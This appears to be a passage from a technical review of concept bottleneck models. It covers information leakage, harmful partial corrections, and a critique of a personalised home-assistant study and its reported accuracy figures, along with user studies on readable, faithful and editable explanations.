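*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy a network loses when it has to derive its answer from attributes. It used birds from 200 species in a photograph collection called CUB, and animals from a successor to Lampert's collection.

| | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 91.9% | 89.3% |
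| Bottleneck, joint training | 70.8% | 87.6% |
| Bottleneck, independent training | 63.9% | 85.2% |
| Most accurate of seven existing bottleneck models | 76.1% | 88.4% |

The drop for animals is small, between one and four points in these rows, but for birds it is at least 15 points. Errors by g are a likely cause of the larger drop. The bottleneck models predicted about 95.6% of the bird attributes correctly, which still leaves about five errors per bird in a list of 112. Independent training does not train f on such errors, which would explain why it did worse than joint training. Missing attributes can't be the cause, because each species in the usual version of the bird data has its own profile of the 112 attributes, which is enough to identify it.

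Outside such datasets, attribute lists are usually incomplete. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026) note in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* that attribute labels for large collections are expensive and that a network trained on a fixed list can't predict attributes outside it. Huang and colleagues' model kept about 93% of its accuracy on birds with a tenth of the attribute labels, but someone still had to choose the attributes. Language models and image-text networks can suggest attributes, but according to Espinosa Zarlenga, models built this way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

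Information theory gives a precise definition of completeness. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. A list of attributes C is complete for a task if

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

which means that, for someone who already knows the attributes, the picture X adds nothing about the answer Y. In the small table of lamp, chandelier, book and newspaper, the last two have identical rows. If the two are equally common and easy to tell apart by sight, the picture adds one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A strict bottleneck has to guess.

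Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 bird attributes to measure the effect of an incomplete list. A strict bottleneck model with independent training predicted the right species 47.6% of the time.

### How information leaks

When g and f are trained jointly, g can pass f information that the attribute list leaves out. For example, g might learn to give "has printing on it" a value of 0.90 for books and 0.99 for newspapers. Both values are close to the correct 1, so the penalty for wrong attributes stays small. But f can learn to output "newspaper" for values above 0.95 and "book" for values below it. A person who reads the attributes sees only that both objects have printing on them.

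This is leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms, with Ĉ_i for the predicted attribute and C_i for the true one:

task leakage: I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

leakage between attributes: I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)

In the example, the true attribute contains no information about whether the object is a book or a newspaper, while the predicted attribute contains one bit. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 would prevent the leakage in this example, but Galliamov and colleagues note that researchers have also found leakage in models with rounded attributes.

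Critics object to leakage mainly because it makes corrections unpredictable. If someone looking at the book sets "has printing on it" to its true value of 1, the model changes its correct answer, "book", to "newspaper". Leakage also makes the explanation incomplete, because the listed attributes no longer fully account for the decision. And f may come to depend on shortcuts, such as a background that happens to appear with certain birds in the training pictures, which can fail in a new place.

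One response to leakage is to limit how much information about the picture the predicted attributes can carry. Galliamov and colleagues added a penalty on this information to joint training. Accuracy on birds rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, and on animals it hardly changed, so reducing leakage doesn't always lower accuracy. One would expect this when the list of attributes is complete, as it is for the birds, because nothing else in the picture is then needed to classify it.

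### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary. Most real attribute lists are incomplete, and a strict model can't use the missing information. In user studies, people have been unwilling to give up accuracy for a readable model. A useful model must therefore use some information beyond the named attributes, and the practical question is how to keep that information from interfering with corrections.

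He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. They assume that each attribute's representation can be split into a part C̄_i, which a person changes when correcting the attribute, and a remainder R_i. R stands for all the remainders together:

sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localisation: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i)

The subscript −i means all attributes except i. Sufficiency requires the remainder to contain all the information about the answer that is in the picture but not in the list. Localisation requires an attribute's own contribution to the answer to be in the part that a person changes. A model would meet both conditions for the book and the newspaper if it gave each a 1 for "has printing on it" and used a separate, unnamed number to distinguish them. Setting the attribute to 1 would then do no damage.

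A model with such unnamed numbers alongside its attributes is known as a hybrid. To make hybrids respond properly to corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective:

L_int = average of L_y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

This term penalizes wrong answers after someone has set every attribute to its true value. Since the model is given the true attributes, the simplest way for it to do well is to use them and reserve the unnamed numbers for everything else. This is a hypothesis about how networks learn, and he offers an experiment as evidence. He trained an ordinary network with this term and no penalty for wrong attributes, each time overwriting 22 of its internal values with the true attributes. Those values came to track the attributes fairly well, with a mean score of 81%, where guessing gives 50%.

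His main test gave a hybrid the same 22 bird attributes plus 500 unnamed numbers. It named the right species in 73.3% of cases, compared with 47.6% for the strict model, and predicted the attributes almost equally well. It also benefited more from corrections. To see whether the two models used attributes in the same way, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five. Two strict models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5, and a hybrid trained without the extra term shared 2.0 with the strict model.

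These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents corrections from working. They are weaker evidence that the hybrid is just as interpretable. The five largest weights belong mostly to named attributes, but 500 smaller weights can together matter more. In at least a quarter of the pictures, the hybrid was right and the strict model was wrong, and much of that advantage presumably came from the unnamed numbers, which a list of attributes would leave out.

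Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with an incomplete list can't fully explain its predictions either. This seems wrong, because a strict model's answer follows from its attribute values, so a person can reconstruct it even when it is mistaken. But a person can't use the incomplete list to explain why the right answer is right. His better reply is that a partial explanation of an accurate answer may be worth more than a full explanation of a wrong one. That depends on whether the user wants a good answer or wants to know how the model reached it.

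### When a few corrections do harm

The extra training term considers only what happens after a person has corrected every attribute. With dozens or hundreds of attributes, nobody will do that. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, with Espinosa Zarlenga among the authors, examined what happens when people correct only some of them. They define the harm of correcting a set S of attributes as

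η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the model's average loss after the corrections and R_∅ its loss before any. A positive value means that true information made the answers worse.

They prove that correcting an attribute can do harm under conditions arbitrarily close to those for benign leakage. In their construction, localisation holds exactly and sufficiency fails by an arbitrarily small amount, yet the correction can increase the expected squared error without limit. The error can grow that large because the answer in the proof is a number that can be scaled up, so the theorem doesn't establish how much harm a correction would do when a model chooses among 200 bird species.

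Lamps with frosted shades illustrate the cause. Suppose g often misses the bulb in these lamps, while one of the unnamed numbers indicates frosted glass. During training, f learns to classify frosted glass without a bulb as "lamp". If a person then correctly sets "contains lightbulbs" to 1, the unnamed number doesn't change, and f receives a combination that was rare in training, so its answer could be anything. The same can happen without any unnamed numbers if a person corrects only one of two attributes that normally occur together.

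Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different lists of 50 attributes from the 312 available for the bird photographs. For each list they trained three hybrids and corrected the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the average loss rose above its starting value at any point.

| Training | Change in loss after all 50 corrections | Largest increase along the way | Harmful orders | Accuracy before corrections |
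|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | +0.0198 | – | – | 77.9% |
| with L_int | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| with L_int and a penalty for each harmful step | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

The penalty in the last row applies whenever correcting one more attribute increases the loss. It removed most of the harm and barely reduced accuracy. Harm was greater when the attribute list left out more of what distinguishes the species. In simulations with known and hidden attributes, harm after full correction also grew as the hidden ones became more important.

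An order counts as harmful if the loss rises even slightly at any point, so the figure of 91.2% sounds worse than it is. If the loss is the usual logarithmic one, an increase of 0.0054 is like lowering the probability of the right species from 80% to 79.6%. But these are averages over many pictures, so a correction that barely changes the average could still make the answer wrong for some birds.

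More worryingly, correcting all 50 listed attributes made the model worse with ordinary training and improved the loss by only 0.0019 with L_int. The hybrids were about 78% accurate, but most of that accuracy seems to have come from the unnamed numbers. If so, correcting the named attributes gives a person little control over the answer.

### What this means for feature norms

Participants in norming studies describe objects without knowing how their descriptions will be used. Suresh and colleagues checked NOVA against similarity judgments, which don't show whether its attributes are complete for any particular task.

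Attribute norms are probably sufficient for training networks to name objects. NOVA has thousands of attributes for 786 objects, so nearly every object should have a unique set. But norms describe kinds of objects, so a network trained on them would get the same labels for every photograph of a lamp, including "emits light" when the lamp is switched off. It could learn to recognise lamps and then reproduce those labels, including the false ones, which would tell us little more than the object's name. Bottleneck models need labels for individual pictures if their attributes are to describe what is in view.

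Norms are almost certainly incomplete for guessing what a user wants, because they leave out whatever is particular to one household, such as which book is a present from a friend. Fu and Sridharan's agent takes its attributes from NOVA as fixed ones and zeros, so no extra information can leak through them, but the agent should lose accuracy wherever an important attribute is missing. However, its scores for recency and for fit with the situation bypass the attributes. These scores serve the same purpose as the unnamed numbers in a hybrid, except that a person can say what each score measures.

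Norms have an advantage when an attribute turns out to be missing. At the rate Suresh and colleagues paid, collecting five human judgments per item for one attribute would cost about $4 for the 66 objects in the simulated home, $50 for NOVA's 786 objects, and $750 for all 11,788 bird photographs. The designer still has to find out which attribute is missing, and a good way to find it is to compare objects that have the same row in the table but that a user treats differently. For example, if a newspaper and a book have the same row, but someone asks for the newspaper every morning and never for the book, the table needs the attribute "appears daily".

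## Does the attribute hierarchy make an assistant more accurate?

In Fu and Sridharan's simulated home, the agent chose the object the user meant for 62.7% of vague commands. GPT-5.1, given the same history of each user, chose correctly for 30.9%. Much of the difference comes from combining attributes into compound concepts, and from learning which kinds of object a user asks for one after another. But none of the eight baselines describes objects by learned embeddings, so the experiment doesn't show whether naming the attributes helps.

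### Five users and 3,000 vague commands

The home has 66 objects and four rooms, and the agent can perform 12 actions. Five people who had no part in designing the agent described their household routines. From these descriptions, Fu and Sridharan built ten sessions per person, each a routine such as making coffee or studying, with 16 commands in a row. The first command of a session names its object. In the other 15, a vaguer expression replaces the name:

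| Level | "Apple" becomes | Objects it could mean, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "fruit" | 6.0 |
| 2 | "food" | 16.6 |
| 3 | "object" | 52.2 |
| 4 | "it" or "that" | 66.0 |

They ran every session at all four levels, which makes 5 × 10 × 15 = 750 commands per level and 3,000 in total. In each run they tested one session and gave the agent the same user's other nine as history. (They report 138 to 150 interactions per user, which probably covers all ten sessions, since nine contain only 144 commands.) In three sessions per user, the user asks for objects that occur in no other session, such as an apricot instead of the usual peach.

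After each command, the program continued as if the agent had chosen correctly, so one mistake could not cause the next.

### From three scores to one choice

The agent first applies logical rules that discard impossible choices. For "switch on", they leave three of the 66 objects: the lamp, the television and the microwave. It then gives each remaining object its scores for situation, preference and recency, scales them to make them comparable, and adds them up with different weights:

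total = a × situation + b × preference + c × recency

Fu and Sridharan estimated the weights a, b and c from the training sessions, and preference always got the largest, between 0.45 and 0.62.

In one of their examples, the agent has just put a book on the table. The user then says "Could you switch on ..." from across the room, and the agent misses the last word.

| | Situation (weight 0.40) | Preference (weight 0.45) | Recency (weight 0.15) | Total |
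|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 0.475 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.42 |
| television | 0.300 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.24 |
| microwave | 0.225 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.19 |

A predefined list links the book, the bookshelf and the table to reading, and WordNet, a database of relations between words, places "lamp" closest to "reading". The user's earlier "switch on" commands mostly involved other things, so the concept score is higher for the television (0.50) than for the lamp (0.08). But two workflow patterns, one leading from printed matter to lights and the other from flat surfaces to lights, add 0.85 to the lamp's score. That brings its preference to 0.93, half of the 1.86 total for all three objects.

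Fu and Sridharan also ran a version in which the agent can ask the user what they mean. It does so when the best total is less than 25% above the second best. Here the lamp's total is 75% above the television's, so the agent switches on the lamp without asking.

### The results

GPT-5.1 received the state of the home, the session so far and the user's history, and reasoned step by step before it answered. The other baselines are versions of the agent with parts removed. Each figure is the percentage of commands for which the method chose the right object without asking.

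| Method | "fruit" | "food" | "object" | "it" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 27.6 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.5 | 33.2 | 23.1 | 20.9 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.1 with the logical filter | 54.0 | 40.4 | 26.3 | 22.9 | 35.9 |
| Situation and recency only | 39.1 | 26.2 | 20.9 | 19.6 | 26.4 |
| The same, plus history by object category | 38.7 | 25.8 | 19.6 | 18.7 | 25.7 |
| The same, plus history by single attribute | 46.2 | 28.4 | 21.8 | 20.9 | 29.3 |
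| The same, plus history by compound concept | 63.1 | 52.0 | 36.4 | 35.6 | 46.8 |
| Full agent without the filter | 62.2 | 52.9 | 45.8 | 35.1 | 49.0 |
| Full agent | 74.2 | 64.4 | 57.3 | 54.7 | 62.7 |

The three "plus" rows each use one kind of history, and the full agent uses compound concepts together with workflow patterns.

When the methods could ask for clarification, the agent asked less often than GPT-5.1 (26.6% of cases versus about 46%) and was still more accurate. But GPT-5.1 decided for itself when to ask, while the agent followed a threshold that Fu and Sridharan had set. A fairer comparison would have both ask equally often, then measure how many of the remaining commands each gets right.

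The agent depends heavily on the right person's history. When Fu and Sridharan gave it another user's, average accuracy fell to 16.0%, ten points lower than with no history. This is good evidence that the agent learns individual habits and doesn't just pick objects that anyone might want. The size of the drop also reflects the test's design, in which users' preferences differ systematically so that history is useful, and the scoring doesn't check whether a history fits the person.

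The agent's accuracy also kept rising as the number of past sessions went from zero to nine, while GPT-5.1 levelled off early and the version based on object categories hardly changed.

### Which part of the hierarchy helps?

Single attributes add little by themselves. With them, the agent scores 29.3%, about three points more than with no user history and slightly less than GPT-5.1. Compound concepts raise the score to 46.8%, and workflow patterns raise it to 62.7%. The gain therefore depends on how the program uses the human-named attributes.

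Fu and Sridharan explain that single attributes work poorly because candidates share so many of them. Suppose an apple and a banana have 700 attributes each and share 600, and the shared ones add 180 to both scores. The banana's other attributes add 30 to its score, and the apple's add 10. When the scores are scaled to sum to 1, the banana has 0.525 and the apple 0.475, which is nearly a tie even though the user clearly prefers things like bananas. Without the shared attributes, the scores would be 0.75 and 0.25.

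Compound concepts avoid some of this problem because the lift threshold excludes every attribute that is true of more than half the objects. Part of the 17.5-point gain over single attributes may therefore come from leaving out common attributes rather than from combining attributes. Testing single attributes without those true of 34 or more objects would show how much, but Fu and Sridharan don't include that test.

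They also do not test workflow patterns without compound concepts. A program could learn from object names alone that a certain user asks for the lamp after the book, so some of the 15.9 points that patterns add may come from using the order of commands, regardless of how the objects are described.

This matters most for rare targets, objects that occur at most five times in the user's history. On these, the version based on object categories gets 16.2% right, compound concepts get 24.2%, and the full agent gets 44.6%. Shared attributes should help most with rare objects, but compound concepts add only 8 points by themselves, and adding patterns gains another 20. Patterns over names can't help with an object that never occurs in the history, so for those targets some of the gain from patterns must come from the compound concepts inside them. For a target that has occurred four or five times,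 patterns over names might be enough.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to the simpler versions, because they all use the full agent's weights. Adding history by object category lowers the average from 26.4% to 25.7%. A version with its own weights could have given that history almost no weight and avoided the drop.

Even the version with compound concepts seems to have this problem. At the "fruit" level, the concept score alone is right about 67% of the time, but combining it with the situation and recency scores lowers that to 63.1%. Fu and Sridharan hypothesize that the three scores together beat any one of them. This holds for the full agent, which is right 74.2% of the time, but apparently not for this version.

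### Did every method face the same commands?

Some of the published percentages are impossible for 750 commands. The agent's score is given as 74.2%, but 556 correct answers out of 750 would round to 74.1% and 557 would round to 74.3%. A score of 74.2% is possible with 225 commands, if 167 answers were correct.

The same holds throughout the results table. All 28 figures for the seven methods that don't use GPT-5.1 are possible with 225 commands, and eight of them are impossible with 750. Only about a quarter of all percentages with one decimal are possible with 225 commands, so this can't be a coincidence. All eight figures for GPT-5.1 are possible with 750 commands, and five of them are impossible with 225. The four figures behind the 16.0% for another user's history are also possible with 750, and all four are impossible with 225.

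Three sessions per user, instead of ten, would give 225 commands. These are probably not the three sessions with unfamiliar objects, because the agent scored 44.6% on rare targets, far below its overall 62.7%. Perhaps Fu and Sridharan first tested three sessions per user and later ran only some of the methods on all ten. GPT-5.1 and the agent would then have been tested on different sets of commands, although the paper states that every method received the same ones. Alternatively, the figures for GPT-5.1 could be averages over several runs on the 225 commands, since averaging five runs could produce any of these figures.

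A different choice of sessions is unlikely to explain a gap of 27 points, but it could easily explain the much smaller gap between GPT-5.1 and the version with single attributes. Fu and Sridharan have published their code, so someone could rerun all nine methods on the same 750 commands.

The random baseline is supposed to choose among the objects that the filter leaves, but it probably ran without the filter. For the word "it", the baseline is right 1.3% of the time, about what guessing among all 66 objects would give (1.5%). If even one command in ten were "switch on", for which the filter leaves three objects, correct guesses on those commands alone would bring its accuracy to 3.3%.

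### How good a baseline is GPT-5.1?

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. The 35.9% is therefore a poor estimate of what a language model would score in late 2026.

The model's weakness on this task was probably real at the time. *Personalizing Embodied Multimodal Large Language Model Agents over Long-term User Interactions* (2026) reports that several agents based on models of text and images often failed to work out from earlier interactions which object a user meant. The paper addresses this with a better organised memory that stores facts about the user's objects separately from past actions. The weakness may therefore come partly from how a model receives the history.

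*TidyBot* (2023), an older experiment, shows how large this effect can be. A version of GPT-3 was given a few examples of where a person keeps things, such as a yellow shirt in the drawer and a black shirt in the closet, and had to decide where to put new objects. With the same examples, it was right 78.5% of the time when it answered directly and 91.2% when it first summarised the examples as a rule, such as light-coloured clothes in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. GPT-5.1 may have formed such rules when it reasoned step by step, but Fu and Sridharan don't mention instructing it to do so.

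Selecting the relevant records may also matter. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) simulated ten households in which a robot had to find objects that residents kept moving. When the robot followed a simple rule, looking first where it had last seen the object, it chose the right room on the first attempt in 82.1% of cases. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open language model, scored 85.2% when it could read the past sightings of that object, a difference too small to be reliable. With only its own written summaries, the same model scored 77.0% at best.

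Finding an object is easier than guessing which one somebody wants, because the last known place is a strong clue. Still, a language model given a suitable extract from the history did about as well as a simple rule, whereas GPT-5.1 did much worse than Fu and Sridharan's rule. Their agent automatically restricts the history to records of the same action, so for "switch on" it ignores "put" and "fetch". GPT-5.1 had to find the relevant records itself. A better baseline would be a current model given only the records for the same action and asked to write down the user's habits first.

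### A small and orderly home

The agent has access to the position and state of every object in the home, and each of the 66 objects has a row in NOVA. A robot would have to recognise the objects first, and recognition mistakes would affect both the filter and the scores.

Fu and Sridharan built the sessions themselves and made each user's preferences consistent. The participants' accounts give the routines some basis in real life, but people describing their habits tend to leave out the exceptions. Routines with a fixed order of steps, such as making coffee, also suit a method that looks for workflow patterns. Fu and Sridharan's users never change their habits, whereas in Wang and Srivastava's households one resident fell ill and stayed at home for ten days. On the first of those days, the robot's accuracy on the objects that had moved fell to about a third with every kind of memory.

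The program also gives the agent the right answer after every command. At 62.7% accuracy, the agent gets between five and six of a session's 15 vague commands wrong. In a real home, the user would have to correct each mistake, or the history would fill with things nobody had asked for.

With only five users, the results are less certain than 3,000 commands suggest. The commands are 750 requests in four wordings, and requests by the same person resemble one another. Wang and Srivastava treat each household as a single unit for this reason. A standard formula shows how much difference this can make:

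effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of requests, m is the number per user, and ρ measures how similar the results are for requests by the same user. With 750 requests, 150 per user and a modest ρ of 0.1, the effective number of requests is 47. The margin of error on the agent's 62.7%, taken as two standard errors, grows from 3.5 to 14 percentage points.

The lead over GPT-5.1 is large enough to hold despite this, especially if the agent did better for each of the five users. But to claim significance at the 99% level, Fu and Sridharan must have treated the commands as more independent than they are, or assumed that the differences between users follow a particular distribution. In a two-sided test that only counts the users for whom the agent did better, even five out of five gives a p-value of 6%.

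An independently designed test would avoid some of these problems. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that control smart homes, includes incomplete requests and tasks that require remembering a preference. It covers devices, so it could test the choice between a lamp and a television but not between an apple and a banana.

### The missing embedding baseline

The version of the agent that uses object categories treats objects in different categories as unrelated, while the versions that use attributes can use partial similarities between them. Learned embeddings also contain partial similarities, so comparing compound concepts with object categories shows that similarity between objects is useful, but not that it has to come from named attributes.

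*TidyBot* did include embeddings. Its simplest methods put each new object wherever the user had put the most similar known object:

| Source of similarity | New objects put in the right place |
|---|---|
| WordNet | 67.5% |
| RoBERTa (text embeddings) | 77.8% |
| CLIP (embeddings from images and captions) | 83.7% |

CLIP did better than GPT-3 without a summary, so embeddings can be a strong baseline in a household task. WordNet came last, even though the researchers had manually matched the 694 objects missing from it. Fu and Sridharan use WordNet to judge whether an object fits the situation.

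CLIP was still 7.5 points behind GPT-3 with a summary. *TidyBot* explains that embeddings record many kinds of similarity, but perhaps not the attribute that matters to a particular user. This result supports describing preferences in words. But GPT-3 chose those words for each user based on a few examples, without a table of norms, so a fixed list of attributes may not be necessary.

Putting embeddings into Fu and Sridharan's agent would be easy, because its concept score is already an average similarity. Write Γ(x) for the set of compound concepts that object x has, n for the number of past records of the same action, and g_r for the object the user wanted in record r. If a record involves a concept whenever that object has it, then

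S_concept(x) = (1/n) Σ_r |Γ(x) ∩ Γ(g_r)|

Each term counts the compound concepts that the candidate shares with one earlier choice. The banana's 0.75 in the fruit example means that it shares, on average, three quarters of a compound concept with the objects in the 98 earlier "put" commands. To use another description of the objects, one only has to replace this count by another measure of similarity, k(x, g_r). For embeddings it could be

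k(x, y) = exp(β cos(x, y))

The constant β controls how much more the closest objects count. With β = 10, an earlier choice with a cosine of 0.8 counts about seven times as much as one with a cosine of 0.6. The cosines between household objects are often close together, so without β the embeddings might produce near-ties, as single attributes do.

Workflow patterns have an equivalent too. If t stands for the objects that the previous command changed, and t_r for those that changed just before record r, the score is

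S_pattern(x) = Σ_r k(t, t_r) k(x, g_r) / Σ_r k(t, t_r)

This gives more weight to occasions when the user had just dealt with similar things. If the user has once asked for the lamp after the book, the chandelier gets a high score after the newspaper. It is not the same formula as Fu and Sridharan's, which uses lift, so the control experiment should use it for every description of the objects:

| Similarity k(x, y) | What the comparison would test |
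|---|---|
| number of shared compound concepts | the current description |
| closeness of learned embeddings | whether the attributes need names |
| number of shared attributes, without the common ones | whether combining attributes helps |
| 1 for the same object, otherwise 0 | whether similarity between objects helps at all |
| number of shared compound concepts, after shuffling NOVA's rows among the objects | whether the content of the attributes matters |

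Everything else would stay the same, including the filter, the situation and recency scores, and the sessions. Each version would need its own weights, estimated from the training sessions. The attributes and the embeddings should also come from the same network, since otherwise the version whose network contained more knowledge about objects would have an advantage. Llama-3-70B would be suitable, because it can answer questions about attributes and researchers can read its internal vectors.

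The experiment would need more users. If the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of 10 points across users, a little over 30 users would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 5 points. The users should supply their real sequences of requests, including the exceptions.

I expect embeddings to do much better than object names, but somewhat worse than compound concepts when a user's preference depends on a single attribute, such as being easy to peel.

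## What a person can check and correct

If an assistant works nearly as well with embeddings as with named attributes, the case for the attributes depends on what people gain from being able to read them. Supporters usually call this transparency, a word that covers three properties, any of which a system can have without the others. A system is readable if a person can understand its parts, such as the attribute "emits light". An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the decision. A system is editable if a person can change one of its parts and the decision changes accordingly.

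### Readable, faithful and editable

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a readable explanation may not be faithful to the model it describes. The paper explains the decisions of one scene-recognition network twice, using attributes from two different collections of labelled photographs. The network seemed to recognise a hockey arena by its grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when explained with one collection, but by "plaything" and "road" when explained with the other. At least one of these explanations must describe the network badly.

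Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built image classifiers whose explanations are faithful by design. A sparse autoencoder inside the network splits an internal vector into parts u_k, and the later layers work only from those parts. For any one picture, these layers amount to a weighted sum:

score for a class = Σ w_k(u) × u_k

In one example, a part that responds to yellow supplies 4.3% of the score for "school bus", and the contributions of all the parts add up to exactly the full score. But removing the yellow part would not necessarily lower the score by 4.3%, because the weights w_k each depend on all the parts and could change. A person also has to name each part by looking at the pictures that activate it.

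Accurate attributes can still give a person little control over a model's output. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) added named attributes to a network that generates pictures of faces. The network's attribute values were right 86% of the time, but it scored only 40% on steerability, which measures whether changing an attribute changes the picture as intended. Leakage can cause a similar problem in classifiers. Huang and colleagues point out that a model that bypasses its named attributes should respond less when someone changes them.

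### Editing the lamp decision

Fu and Sridharan publish every score behind the previous section's example, in which the agent has put a book on the table and then hears "Could you switch on ...". Splitting the weighted history score into the user's earlier choices and the workflow patterns shows where each total comes from:

| | Situation | Earlier choices | Workflow patterns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
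| lamp | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| television | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.24 |
| microwave | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.19 |

The lamp owes about half its total to its two patterns, the one from printed matter (0.55 before weighting) and the one from flat surfaces (0.30). Suppose the user no longer wants the lamp on after putting a book away. Deleting one or both patterns has these effects:

| Deleted pattern | Lamp | Television | Microwave | Lead of the best over the second | What the agent does |
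|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 72% | switches on the lamp |
| flat surfaces to lights | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 41% | switches on the lamp |
| printed matter to lights | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 10% | asks |
| both | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 22% | asks |

With both patterns gone, the television leads the microwave by 22%, just under the 25% threshold, so the agent asks what the user meant. This seems right, because the user's earlier choices favour the two about equally. (The leads come from unrounded totals; the published trace gives 75% for the first row because it uses rounded ones.)

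A person can work out these results with a calculator before making the edit, but they are hard to guess. The two patterns supplied 0.21 of the lamp's total, but deleting them lowers that total by 0.19 and raises the television's by 0.10, because the program rescales the history scores to add up to 1.

The edit may not last, however. The user's history still contains the occasions when the lamp followed the book, so the program would find the same patterns the next time it searched that history. To prevent this, the user would have to delete those records, or the program would have to keep a list of forbidden patterns. Fu and Sridharan write that people can audit and revise the agent's concepts and patterns, but nobody does so in their experiments.

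There may also be more than two patterns to delete. If the program keeps the smaller sets it combines into each compound concept, the same habit would appear as 4 to 16 patterns, and deleting one would leave the rest. The trace shows only one pattern from printed matter to lights, perhaps because the program removes near-duplicates.

### What the trace leaves unexplained

The trace includes short comments, and one of them does not match the computation. Next to the lamp's situation score is the remark that "the lamp fits a reading situation best". But the score is a Wu–Palmer similarity, which depends only on where two words stand in WordNet's hierarchy of kinds:

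similarity(a, b) = 2 × depth(nearest shared category) / (depth(a) + depth(b))

The formula uses depth, which is the number of steps from the top of the hierarchy. It doesn't represent the fact that people read by lamplight. If the lamp, the television and the microwave have the same nearest shared category with "reading", the lamp scores highest only because it is fewer steps from the top. This doesn't change which object ranks first here, since the lamp would still lead by 41% if all three had the same situation score.

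The word "reading" comes from Fu and Sridharan's predefined list of associations, in which the book scores 0.9 for reading, the bookshelf 0.6 and the table 0.1. These add up to 1.6, which is more than the 0.8 for dining, which comes from the table alone. A person can read and change these numbers, but would need other evidence to decide whether 0.9 is right.

Language models supplied most of the attribute entries. Nobody can inspect the models' reasons, but a person can still check whether an entry is right, such as whether a lamp contains a lightbulb. At the rate the NOVA researchers paid, five human judgments on each of the 66 × 3,983 entries for the simulated home would cost about $17,000. A single wrong entry can change a decision. If the table lacked "contains lightbulbs" for the lamp, the compound concept for lights would not apply to it, and the lamp would lose the support of both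 patterns.

### How many attributes can people use?

Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to guess which of four scenes a network had predicted for a photograph. Three groups first marked which attributes from a list of 8, 16 or 32 were present, and a program turned their marks into a score for each scene. A fourth group saw example pictures instead.

| Explanation | Present attributes that people recognised | Median time per picture | Correct predictions of the network's answer |
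|---|---|---|---|
| 8 attributes | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 attributes | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 attributes | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the attribute groups, the last column shows how often the scene with the highest score matched the network's answer. The researchers used only pictures for which correct marks would lead to that answer, so a 100% match was possible. The third that did not match therefore comes entirely from attributes that people overlooked or marked by mistake. The small lead over example pictures could easily be due to chance, because results varied widely within each group.

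When participants could choose how many attributes an explanation used, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6% preferred 64. The average object in the simulated home has at least 266 compound concepts. A program can show just the largest contributions, but then the explanation is incomplete. In the example where the agent chooses a banana over an apple, the trace describes two of the banana's compound concepts and puts a quarter of the banana's concept score under "other concepts".

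Even a short and complete explanation can make people worse at noticing a mistake. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in people's behavior came from the presentation. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its good predictions more closely than others did.

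The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. The difference almost disappeared when people were shown a note that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the weights also did better when they had made their own estimate before seeing the model. For the lamp decision, pointing out that the user has mostly switched on other appliances might therefore help more than printing every score.

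### Do people's corrections help?

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested corrections in two studies with 705 people in total. In one, each person classified ten emails as fraudulent or legitimate. In the other, each classified ten photographs as one of two species of sparrow. A concept bottleneck model with six attributes, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest", was right about eight of the ten items. Participants got different amounts of help from it:

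| Help from the model | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76% | 73% |
| its answer | 81% | 79% |
| its answer and attributes | 83% | 82% |
| the same, with attributes that people could change | 83% | 83% |

People who saw the attributes along with the model's answer were two to four points more accurate than people who saw only the answer, but the difference was not statistically significant. The attributes helped more with the emails the model got wrong. People who saw them classified 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

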